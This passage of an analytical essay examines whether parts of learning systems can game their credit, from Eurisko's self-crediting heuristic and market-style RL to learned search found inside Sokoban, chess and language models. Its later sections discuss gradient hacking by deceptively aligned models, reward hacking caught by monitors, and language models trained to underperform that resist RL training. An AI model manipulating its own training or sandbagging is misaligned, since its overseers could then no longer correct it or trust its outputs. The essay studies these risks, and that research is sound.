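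Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They remedy it by including at least two primitives that make the same change, so that the two highest bids should be equal and no money appears. They prove that in such a "cloned" society, it is a Nash equilibrium for every primitive to bid the true long-term value of its action, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own bid. This equilibrium also gives the best policy for the whole society. But training doesn't necessarily find this equilibrium. For example, if two primitives value an item at 1 and 2, bids of 100 and 0 are also an equilibrium, and the primitive that values the item less wins.

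The researchers tested the payment rules on a chain of six states, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end and a limit of 20 steps. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, the primitive for moving left learned to outbid the one for moving right, although moving right was always correct. This happened even when the primitives had clones, whose bids could differ because each bid was drawn at random. Societies with clones found the correct policy with the least training when sellers received the same second-highest bid that buyers paid. No society without clones found it.

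Reinforcement learning found this loophole in the payment rule during training by searching over bids and reinforcing the profitable ones. Nobody checked whether the bidding networks also ran searches themselves, though with only six states there was little to search.

Chang and colleagues also applied the method to larger problems. In one, the primitives had to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits until an existing classifier could classify them correctly. The cloned society averaged a return of 0.933 out of 1, so market-style credit can work on problems larger than toy chains.

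In a later proposal, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest dividing the world into separate goods, so that each agent has to value only the parts it uses. They describe the agents in such markets as programs rather than utility-maximizers. *Economy of Minds*, another later proposal, gives bids and wealth to agents that share one language model but have different prompts. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists mathematics, finance and hardware design among its tasks. A language model might be able to reason about a payment rule and plan around it, which Hayek's short programs presumably couldn't. If such an agent made money without contributing, it would be harder to rule out search.

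### Exploitation without search

The clearest examples of parts that exploit a rule without searching come from biology and from a simulation of it. A mouse normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to half its offspring. But breeding experiments show that males with one copy of the *t-haplotype*, a stretch of DNA on chromosome 17, typically pass it to about 90 percent or more of their offspring, and some variants reach 99 percent. Its genes produce substances that impair all of the male's sperm, and another that protects only the sperm carrying the t-haplotype.

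The usual rule, which gives each copy an equal chance of being inherited, is fair. The t-haplotype gets around it by disabling its competitors, which is more like tampering with the record of credit than exploiting a flaw in how credit is assigned. This does considerable harm to the mouse, since males with two copies are sterile and many variants kill embryos that inherit two. Natural selection kept the t-haplotype because it spread, but as a piece of DNA it doesn't represent its own transmission rate or compare ways of raising it.

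Ray (1996) found something similar in the parasites that evolved in Tierra, a simulation in which short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory. One of the first adaptations was a program that had lost almost half its code and used its neighbours' copies of the missing part. With only half as much to copy, it could reproduce almost twice as fast as its hosts. It had come to exploit the system by losing code, without needing an added search procedure.

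Selection can therefore produce parts that exploit a credit rule without optimizing anything themselves. The t-haplotype and Tierra's parasites are stronger evidence of this than the artificial economies, because we know how the first two work, whereas Baum and Durdanovic never described their money-making agents. H59 needs no more explanation than these parasites do. But most of the parts in these systems were too simple to search for loopholes, so we can't infer from these experiments how often selection would favour searching in parts that were capable of it.

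## Whether a part of a gradient-trained network can game its credit

Eurisko stored credit in fields that its heuristics could write to, but a neural network trained by gradient descent has no such fields. The training process calculates how each weight (one of the network's adjustable numbers) affects the error, so H59's trick of assigning itself credit doesn't work here. Other tricks might work, though most of them don't require the part that benefits to do any search.

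### Credit as a slope

At each training step, gradient descent changes a weight $w$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the derivative. Difference credit measures the effect of removing a whole part, while the derivative measures how fast the loss changes as one weight changes. *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what Holland's bucket brigade was trying to do.

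Suppose a very small network has two parts, with weights $a$ and $b$, and should output 3:

$$y = a + \max(0,\, b - 10), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-3)^2$$

The second part contributes nothing unless $b$ is above 10. If we start with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 1, the derivative for $a$ is $-2$ and the derivative for $b$ is 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step raises $a$ to 1.2 and leaves $b$ unchanged.

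Many training set-ups add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the decay is 1 percent, $a$ settles at about 2.73, where the gradient's upward push balances the shrinkage. Nothing pushes $b$ back up, so it falls to 0.73 after 100 steps and to about 0.01 after 500.

Signing a record of contributors, as H59 did, wouldn't help the second part. The signature would affect that part's update only if it changed the network's output, and then only according to how that change affected the loss.

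The gradient still doesn't measure contribution, however. Without decay, $a$ would settle at exactly 3 and its gradient would be zero, the same as that of the idle part $b$, even though the whole output depends on $a$. Their gradients would differ only after a disturbance, when the gradient would move $a$ back to 3 but leave $b$ where it was.

One part can also affect how much another part learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a language model with two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One adapter learns from reward hacks that a monitor has detected, and the other is meant to be kept. If the first adapter already makes undetected hacks likely too, training pushes the second adapter less strongly to produce them.

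In a simple policy that picks one of a few answers, the update toward a rewarded answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability. An adapter that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore cuts the other adapter's update to a tenth of its size. Researchers arranged this on purpose, and the method sometimes failed to remove the hacking. But it shows that a part's updates depend on what the other parts already do, so one part has some room to influence another's credit.

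### Exploiting a critic's mistakes

An exact gradient doesn't help much if the loss relies on a bad estimate. In reinforcement learning (RL), there is usually no correct answer to compare an action with, and the reward may come much later. *Actor-critic* methods deal with this by training two parts. The *actor* is the policy that chooses actions, and the *critic* is a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward from situation $s$. After each action, the program estimates the action's advantage as

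$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is again the discount for delay. It then adjusts the actor's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. The action becomes more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

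Suppose the actor can go left or right from a state worth 5, with no immediate reward and no discounting. Going left leads to a state worth 5, which the critic estimates correctly. Going right leads to a state worth 2, which the critic estimates at 8. Going right then gets an advantage of $8 - 5 = +3$ when it should get $2 - 5 = -3$, so training makes the actor go right more often.

This actor could consist of a single number, its probability of going right, so it could not carry out a search. The training process found the flaw in the critic's judgement by trying both actions and reinforcing the one that got more credit, though an observer might say the actor found the flaw. Similarly, Eurisko found the loophole that H59 used.

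Overestimates cause more trouble than underestimates because the actor learns to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The higher of the two estimates averages $+0.5$. So even a critic whose errors average zero will, on average, overestimate the actions the actor prefers.

Researchers had studied this problem in methods that always pick the highest-rated action. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that it persists in actor-critic learning. An existing remedy, Double DQN, had reduced overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 on 49 Atari games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), but Fujimoto and colleagues found it ineffective for actor-critic methods. They trained two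 critics and used the lower estimate when calculating what the critics should learn to predict:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the critics' estimates for the next state $s'$ and action $a'$. In the two-action example, if the critics' errors are independent, the better-looking action now gets an average estimate of $-0.125$ instead of $+0.5$. In practice the two critics learn from the same data and probably share some errors. If they shared all of them, taking the lower estimate would not reduce the overestimate.

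*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends this remedy, which it calls deliberately pessimistic, because underestimates may slow learning while overestimates can pull the actor toward "illusory high-value actions". Newer critics that predict a whole distribution of returns also overestimate returns, so *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses the distribution with the lower average. *ADDQ* (2025) tested an estimator that adapts its correction to the situation. The estimator improved on single and double critics but couldn't match the 2018 method on simulated robot tasks.

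Overestimation can be hard to notice during training because estimates can spike, corrupt the policy and recover without visibly changing the loss curve, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) checks for overestimation more directly by subtracting the return the policy achieves from the value the network predicted. In the left-right example, this gives $8 - 2 = 6$ for the state on the right.

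Training may also correct the critic's estimate. If each visit to the state on the right closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value, the estimate drops below 5 after seven visits, and going right starts to lose credit. This doesn't require the actor to detect anything. But if training uses only old recordings that don't include that state, the correction never happens.

### Keeping the judging part separate

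Demski offers a conjectural argument that some split between acting and judging may be unavoidable. A system that learns to predict can compare each prediction with what happened. A system that learns to act sees the result of the action it took but not of the alternatives, so it needs a predictive part to judge whether the action was good. He also notes that some methods adjust a policy directly from rewards, but their updates are much noisier and, he suspects, they need to encounter similar situations repeatedly.

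If the split between actor and critic is necessary, rewards for good results must not corrupt the critic. A critic trained for accuracy has to lower its estimate when it predicts 8 and the actor gets 2. If we instead trained the critic to make the actor look successful, it could raise the estimate to 80.

Some real systems come close to this. In methods like the one Fujimoto and colleagues developed, training adjusts the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The calculation runs through the critic's weights, but the program updates only the actor's. If a programmer accidentally let the same update change the critic too, gradient descent could improve the actor's rating by inflating the critic's estimates. That would be a neural version of H59, although it would involve no heuristic or plan.

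Demski doubts that complete separation is practical. A predictive part with limited computing power should concentrate on what matters for action, so practical concerns have to influence it somehow. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* he worries that this would allow something like the bucket brigade's parasites. Eurisko had almost no such separation until Lenat added the protected meta-level.

### Demons in imperfect search

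Even with a correct loss, gradient descent can go wrong because it uses only the local slope. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes a ball rolling down a landscape with many dimensions, pushed by bumps beside its path. The ball tends to stay near bumps that steer it effectively, and over time the bumps around it become high walls that keep it from better routes. Wentworth calls the result a *demon*, a feedback loop that exploits the imperfections of a search more and more effectively.

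Another of Wentworth's examples is a company that is supposed to maximize profit. Managers choose actions that make them look good, and some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it easier to look good without making a profit. Unlike bumps, managers can plan. Wentworth takes no position on how intelligent demons are.

A simulation from February 2020 tried to produce a demon in a simple mathematical landscape. Its loss was

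$$L(x) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\, S_j(x)$$

The first term pulls the ball steadily toward ever larger $x_0$. Each $S_j$ is a repeating pattern of hills built from five random waves, and its strength depends on $x_j$. If pattern 7 happens to push the ball toward larger $x_7$, it grows stronger and pushes harder. With $\epsilon = 0.0025$, the patterns are negligible at first. But once $x_7$ reached 100, a part of pattern 7 that slopes against the ball with a steepness of 4 would cancel the first term's pull.

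The ball started at zero and took 5,000 steps of fixed length, with some random noise. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns rapidly strengthened itself, and from about step 4,000 the ball was stuck in a valley. The simulation's author conceded that the model was contrived, because the feedback was built in, and that it gave little evidence of how common demons are in real training.

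One could object that this is just a local minimum, a low point from which every small step leads uphill. Wentworth answered that a demon is defined by a selection process in which bumps compete and the ones that steer the ball better win, whatever the shape of the trap. The simulation allows for such competition but doesn't show that it happened. One reader got a similar trap with only one pattern, and so with no rivals to select among, and suggested that the ball might just get caught on the first suitable ridge. It would help settle this to run the full simulation many times and check whether the strongest pattern usually wins or just the first one the ball meets.

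In the discussion under *Demons in Imperfect Search*, one commenter bet that if Lenat had let Eurisko run forever, it would have stayed stuck with the self-crediting heuristic, H59, and never moved on to anything cleverer. On that view, H59 was only a local minimum, without the continuing competition that would make it a demon. This seems plausible for a fixed credit rule, since H59's score was already almost at the maximum.

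Another commenter pointed out that a self-reinforcing loop isn't necessarily an optimizer. The simulation is a good example, because a sum of waves trapped the ball. By the 2019 definition, the simulation's only optimizer was the gradient descent that moved the ball.

### Gradient hacking

*Gradient hacking* is the hypothesis that a model could affect its own training on purpose, rather than by accident as demons do. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* defines it for a *deceptively aligned* mesa-optimizer, one that acts as if it shared the base objective so that training doesn't change its real objective. Such a system might act so that gradient descent updates it the way it prefers.

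Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* gives a broader definition, under which a model gradient hacks if it knows something about the possible courses of its training that the training algorithm doesn't use, and uses that knowledge to influence its training at least for a while. Ngo now prefers *credit hacking* as the general term. H59 may have affected how Eurisko treated it, but as Lenat describes the heuristic, it had no knowledge of that kind.

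A gradient hacker would need to represent, at least roughly, how its present behaviour will change its weights and which changes would serve its objective, and then choose its behaviour accordingly. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) gives the human example of someone who refuses a drug because they expect that taking it would make them want more, and they don't want that desire. They can avoid the change only because they can predict it and compare it with what they want now.

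A gradient hacker is the forecasting version of H59, with weight updates in place of Worth. It ranks options by an internal objective, so it is already an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Gradient hacking therefore can't explain how a mesa-optimizer first arises. We also can't infer gradient hacking merely from seeing that one part of a network has changed the training of another.

Some writers use the term more loosely. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), which labels its ideas speculative, describes two possible kinds of mesa-optimizer, only one of which works out gradient hacking for itself. Its biological comparison is meiotic drive, the biased inheritance that the t-haplotype produces in mice without any search.

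The main argument that gradient hacking would be extremely difficult is that gradient descent also changes the weights that produce the attempt. Let the output be $y = a + b$, with a target of 3, and suppose $a = 3$ and $b = -0.5$, so that $b$ lowers the output to 2.5. Gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount because the loss depends only on their sum. Without weight decay, they end at $a = 3.25$ and $b = -0.25$.

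So the second part has permanently changed the first, but has itself changed equally. This happened without a plan, since $b$ is just a number. A real gradient hacker would need to bring about its intended change in other weights before training altered the weights that made it pursue that change.

Ngo thinks gradient descent would eventually overcome gradient hacking unless the model could get itself stuck at a local optimum it preferred, and he expects such optima to be rare in landscapes with so many dimensions. But he adds that a decision to hack might draw on general reasoning and knowledge that are hard to change through training, so other weights might move much further than the ones responsible for the decision. The effect might matter even if it lasted only until the model was deployed.

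Hubinger is more worried, and thinks a deceptive model wouldn't find gradient hacking very hard once it had the idea. Ngo doubts that the mechanism Hubinger describes would work. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture, in which an agent inside a larger network intentionally reshapes the loss landscape. This is the closest picture to H59's position in Eurisko. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes attempts to construct an example by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

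More recent evidence is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a post from March 2026, considers whether a model that is hiding an ability could stop *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) from bringing it out. SFT trains a model on examples with known correct answers. The post compares a model attempting this with researchers who try to make a model's safety properties survive later fine-tuning. These researchers can optimize the weights directly and control the data, yet a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo the protection they add. Resisting fine-tuning should be even harder for a model that can influence only its own outputs and internal states.

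This is a reasonable argument about current models and supervised training, though not a direct test. The methods for protecting models may just be poor, and they are usually applied after most of the training, whereas a mesa-optimizer might emerge earlier. The post's conclusion is also limited to models of roughly human ability.

Reinforcement learning gives a model more influence over its training because its own actions determine what it learns from. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that language models fine-tuned to underperform could resist some RL training, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about influencing training when they know enough about the training.

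Those experiments concern whole models. A search found no published experiment in which one part of a network deliberately steered its own updates at the expense of the rest. It is also unclear what such a part would gain. H59 had its own score, but a group of weights has only its current values and its effect on the output. The closest it could come to having a high Worth is keeping those values while training changes the weights around it. Like the first part of the two-part network, it could do that just by being useful.

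## Looking inside networks for search and reward-like signals

A part of a network that deliberately steered its own training would already have to be an optimizer, and researchers can look for optimizers directly. H59 survives only in Lenat's description, but anyone with a copy of a trained network can read and overwrite all its weights and *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

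### What a search would look like from inside

The 2019 definition suggests four things to look for:

1. **Alternatives.** Some activations stand for two or more options available at the same moment.
2. **A ranking quantity.** Each option has a number attached that measures how good it is.
3. **A choice caused by the ranking.** The option with the best number wins because of that number.
4. **A predictable change.** If we raise the number for a losing option far enough, that option wins.

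The forecasting version of H59 has all four. In the earlier example, it signed a conjecture because it predicted 3 points for signing and 1 for raising the conjecture's Worth. If we overwrite the 1 with a 5 while H59 is running, it should raise the conjecture's Worth instead. The threshold version has a cut-off we could change, but it has no number to overwrite that measures how good signing would be.

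The third and fourth requirements call for different experiments. If destroying a quantity makes performance collapse, the network needs that quantity but may not use it to rank options. Raising the quantity for one option and seeing the network choose that option is much better evidence of ranking.

A part that met all four would be an optimizer. To be the kind people suspect H59 of being, it would also have to rank its options by its own credit.

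### Routes in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks studied are *model-free*, meaning their designers gave them no simulator of the game and no planning procedure, so any search they do comes from training. They do have memory, and they run the same three layers three times before every move.

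Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first guessed how such a network might represent a plan. For each square, the network might record the direction in which a box will next leave that square, if one ever does, and the direction from which the player will next arrive. They then trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. Each probe received only the network's 32 activations for one square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board, and the directions they decoded formed routes from boxes to targets.

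A probe can also find information the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plans would change the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one. In the network's activations, they added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. With patterns from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

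The plans also improved when the agent had more time before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves, the decoded plan matched its eventual actions more closely. In a related experiment, such a network received the opening position ten times before it could move, and its solve rate rose by 4.7 percent. H59, as Lenat describes it, would not have benefited from extra time.

These experiments show that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but not that it ranks plans. Bush and colleagues overwrote the plan itself rather than any values the network might use to choose between plans. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is a set of examples where a decoded route ran into a problem and a better one replaced it.

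Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by reading the weights of a similar network, trained for two billion moves. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
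2. Its weights extend these fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, preferring straight lines to turns.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other in proportion to its own strength, and the stronger one survives.

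The fourth step contains a number that ranks the options, which was missing from the earlier study. In a level with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections through which the directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

They could also change which route the network chose. They started it with two partly drawn routes in memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. Normally the network chooses short routes because they take less time to draw.

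Other tests covered more levels. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3 percent of cases. The researchers also tested the network's own mechanism for erasing routes in 512 levels by making the negative numbers positive. This preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9 percent for channels that hold short-term ones. The same general structure appeared in four other training runs.

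Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act in a world rather than just fit data. This seems fair for the network as a whole, which meets all four requirements, although the evidence for the fourth comes mainly from hand-built examples. One could object that the network only partly represents its objective, because a route's strength doesn't measure its length and the preference for short routes comes from how quickly the network draws them. The account also leaves much unexplained, such as how the network switches between boxes and why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

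The preference for whichever route connects first also differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 per move, so six extra pushes should have reduced the reward by at least 0.6. This mismatch is harmless in ordinary levels, but it is an example of a learned criterion that differs from the base objective.

The channels compete over where the box goes, which looks a little like the auctions in Baum's Hayek machine. But a channel that wins a square pays nothing and collects nothing, so it has no balance to protect or inflate.

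### Future moves in a chess network

Some of the earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

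Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If those activations hold nothing important, the answer should barely change. But patching the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply, in the tenth layer, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

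They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. This connection is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

So the network uses a future move to choose the present one. That is look-ahead, but a network could follow one promising line without comparing it with any other. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. He also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves.

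This is evidence that Leela represents alternative lines and that its choice between them shifts in a predictable direction. Nobody has yet found a score for each line inside Leela. Disrupting a line's squares may lower such a score, or it may just remove the line from consideration.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, a network could contain a complete search that has little effect on its behavior, so the third requirement needs its own test.

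### Planning a rhyme

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained patterns for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Normally it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

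The candidate words are alternatives, and the intervention changed the choice in a sensible way. It is less clear what ranks them. The strength of each pattern may determine the ranking, or the model may have already selected "rabbit" and kept "habit" as a leftover association. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt examined, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to every input.

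Even if the ranking were clear, it would only cover words for a poem. This kind of search can begin and end within one line of text, and it needn't reflect any objective the model has elsewhere.

### Learning a line from a prompt

The word "mesa-optimization" also appears in a quite different line of research. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (Johannes von Oswald and co-authors, 2023) argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to perform an internal optimization step when they predict from examples in their input.

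A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the input contains the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and asks what goes with 3. One way to answer is to fit a line $y = wx$ by reducing the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2$$

If we start at $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. With $\eta = 0.2$, that is $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, and the prediction for 3 is 6. We can also write the prediction for a new input $x$ as

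$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified form of attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions, computes this kind of sum. A transformer can therefore take a gradient step without changing any of its own weights.

Whether this counts as search depends on how much of the procedure the network carries out. The 2019 paper treats machine-learning algorithms as optimizers, so a network that ran many such steps could reasonably count as one, with squared error as its mesa-objective. The case is weaker for a network that takes a single step from a fixed starting point, because it computes one sum and never compares two values of $w$. The squared error explains why the sum works, but the network may contain no number that represents the error,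 just as the tidied-up version of H59 kept the cut-off of 800 but not the calculation that justified it.

Fitting data also differs from pursuing a goal in the world. A fitting procedure changes its estimate to match the data, but a system that pursued low error as a goal could also change the data, for example by arranging for every future answer to be zero. The sum above does not include any evaluation of that option. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that in-context regression is not agentic behaviour.

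### Signals that track success

H59's Worth was a running score, and several groups have looked for something similar inside language models. Most of this work concerns the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the estimated advantage that a critic supplies to an actor, where $V(s)$ is again the estimated future reward from situation $s$. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, with no discount, and a model has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. If its next line of working raises the chance to 80 percent and it has not yet received any reward, the TD error is $+0.3$. If the line instead contains a mistake that lowers the chance to 20 percent, the error is $-0.3$.

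In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a game in which it had to choose left or right twice to reach a reward. The model played 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven, and often found the best sequence. A standard temporal difference (TD) learning rule predicted its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards.

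To find the signal, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, correlated with the TD error at 0.58. Switching off this one feature made Llama play significantly worse. So Llama seems to use something like a TD error to learn from the rounds in its prompt, although it was trained to predict text.

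However, a similar signal appeared in a task without rewards. The researchers showed Llama a random walk through a network of named points and asked it to predict the next name. They compared Llama's features with a TD error about which points would come up later, and found a correlation of 0.60. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. Even perfect knowledge of the network would give only about 25 percent, since each point had about four neighbours. No point was better than any other, so this error signal can't have measured success.

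In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for reward signals in individual neurons, their term for single coordinates of a model's internal state. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and its accuracy stayed roughly the same after they removed more than 99 percent of its inputs. They call the remaining neurons *value neurons*. Another small group, which they call *dopamine neurons*, tracks the TD error from one paragraph of reasoning to the next.

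These names come from an analogy with the brain and shouldn't be given much weight. Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons predict success only modestly well. Given one question the model will answer correctly and one it will answer incorrectly, they score the first higher 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone achieves 62 percent. The neurons' predictions are considerably better by the end of the answer.

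Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, normally solved 75.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, it solved between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The researchers also tested factual recall in one layer, where the intervention barely reduced it.

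The fall to 1.2 percent looks more like damage to something basic than evidence that the model needs a value signal to reason, because a forecast of success shouldn't be necessary for doing arithmetic. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and say one possible explanation is that the value neurons overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. A more informative experiment would raise the value signal for one wrong line of reasoning and test whether the model then becomes more likely to choose that line.

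The researchers did use the dopamine neurons to choose between options. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations, a probe on its activations scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the next step. Average accuracy over three models rose to 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when one of the four was chosen at random. The combined system ranks alternatives and chooses one based on the ranking, but the researchers' program does the comparing, so the system is an optimizer by design, like the planning procedure in TreeQN.

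### The four requirements applied

| Study | Alternatives | Ranking quantity | Choice caused by ranking | Predictable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes: routes | Not isolated | The plan causes moves; ranking untested | Only by overwriting the plan |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes: routes | Yes: strength of activation | Yes | Yes, mainly in hand-built levels |
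| Jenner and colleagues, chess | One line of play | Not found | A future move affects the present one | Not tested |
| Cruz, chess | Yes: two lines | Not found | Unclear | Often, by disrupting one line |
| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Yes: candidate words | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, by suppressing a word |
| Von Oswald and co-authors, regression | No, for a single step | Squared error, perhaps only implicit | No comparison to cause it | No ranking to alter |
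| Demircan and colleagues, TD errors | Yes: left or right | Possibly: value estimates | Switching off the signal hurts play | Not tested for one option |
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | Only with an outside program | Yes: predicted success | Only with an outside program | Not tested inside the model |

### Values without goals, and searches without self-interest

A value signal is part of a mesa-objective only if something uses it to choose. Someone watching a chess game can estimate White's chances after every move without wanting White to win or influencing the game. We also need to know how the signal affects the choice, because a model playing to lose could use the same estimates as one playing to win and choose the move with the lowest one.

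The Sokoban network is a good example because its training method required a critic, so it outputs an estimate of future reward alongside each move. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in its planned routes. If so, the network forms its plan before it estimates the value. Overwriting the value output during play wouldn't change the current move, since moves come from a separate output.

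Finding a search and an internal score in the same network also doesn't show that the search serves the score. If the Sokoban network searched for plans that raised its own value estimate, it should presumably have selected the 7-square route over the 13-square one, since fewer active squares mean fewer penalized moves. It selected the longer route when that route reached the target with the stronger activation. This is only one level, and the counting explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that the search works to connect boxes to targets rather than to raise the value estimate.

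To apply the same test to any part suspected of seeking credit, researchers would need to separate the internal score from the outcome it usually accompanies and see which one the search follows. None of the studies here found a part that ranked its options by the credit it would receive, but none was designed to find one.

### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an essay that drew replies in August 2022, before any of these studies, argued that we shouldn't expect to find much search. It disputes the argument that training will tend to find a search procedure because search is a compact substitute for a long list of responses. According to the essay, human programmers want compactness because their time is expensive and computing is cheap. Gradient descent adjusts a network that has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of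 computation per step, and a shorter description gives it no large advantage. A search uses that computation to evaluate options that it then discards, when the same computation might support a better set of direct responses.

The essay limits its claim to processes that evaluate many candidates, and does not rule out networks that steer like thermostats. It also makes an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit and give direct responses no advantage.

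Sokoban fits this exception almost perfectly. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied trained on 900,000 different levels, and small changes to a level can change its solution. The network could also search with few resources, because it reuses the same layers and carries unfinished plans over from one move to the next. The mechanism that picks between routes appeared after 19 million moves, less than 1 percent of the way through training. So gradient descent can find a search early and reliably when the task requires one and the network's architecture can run it.

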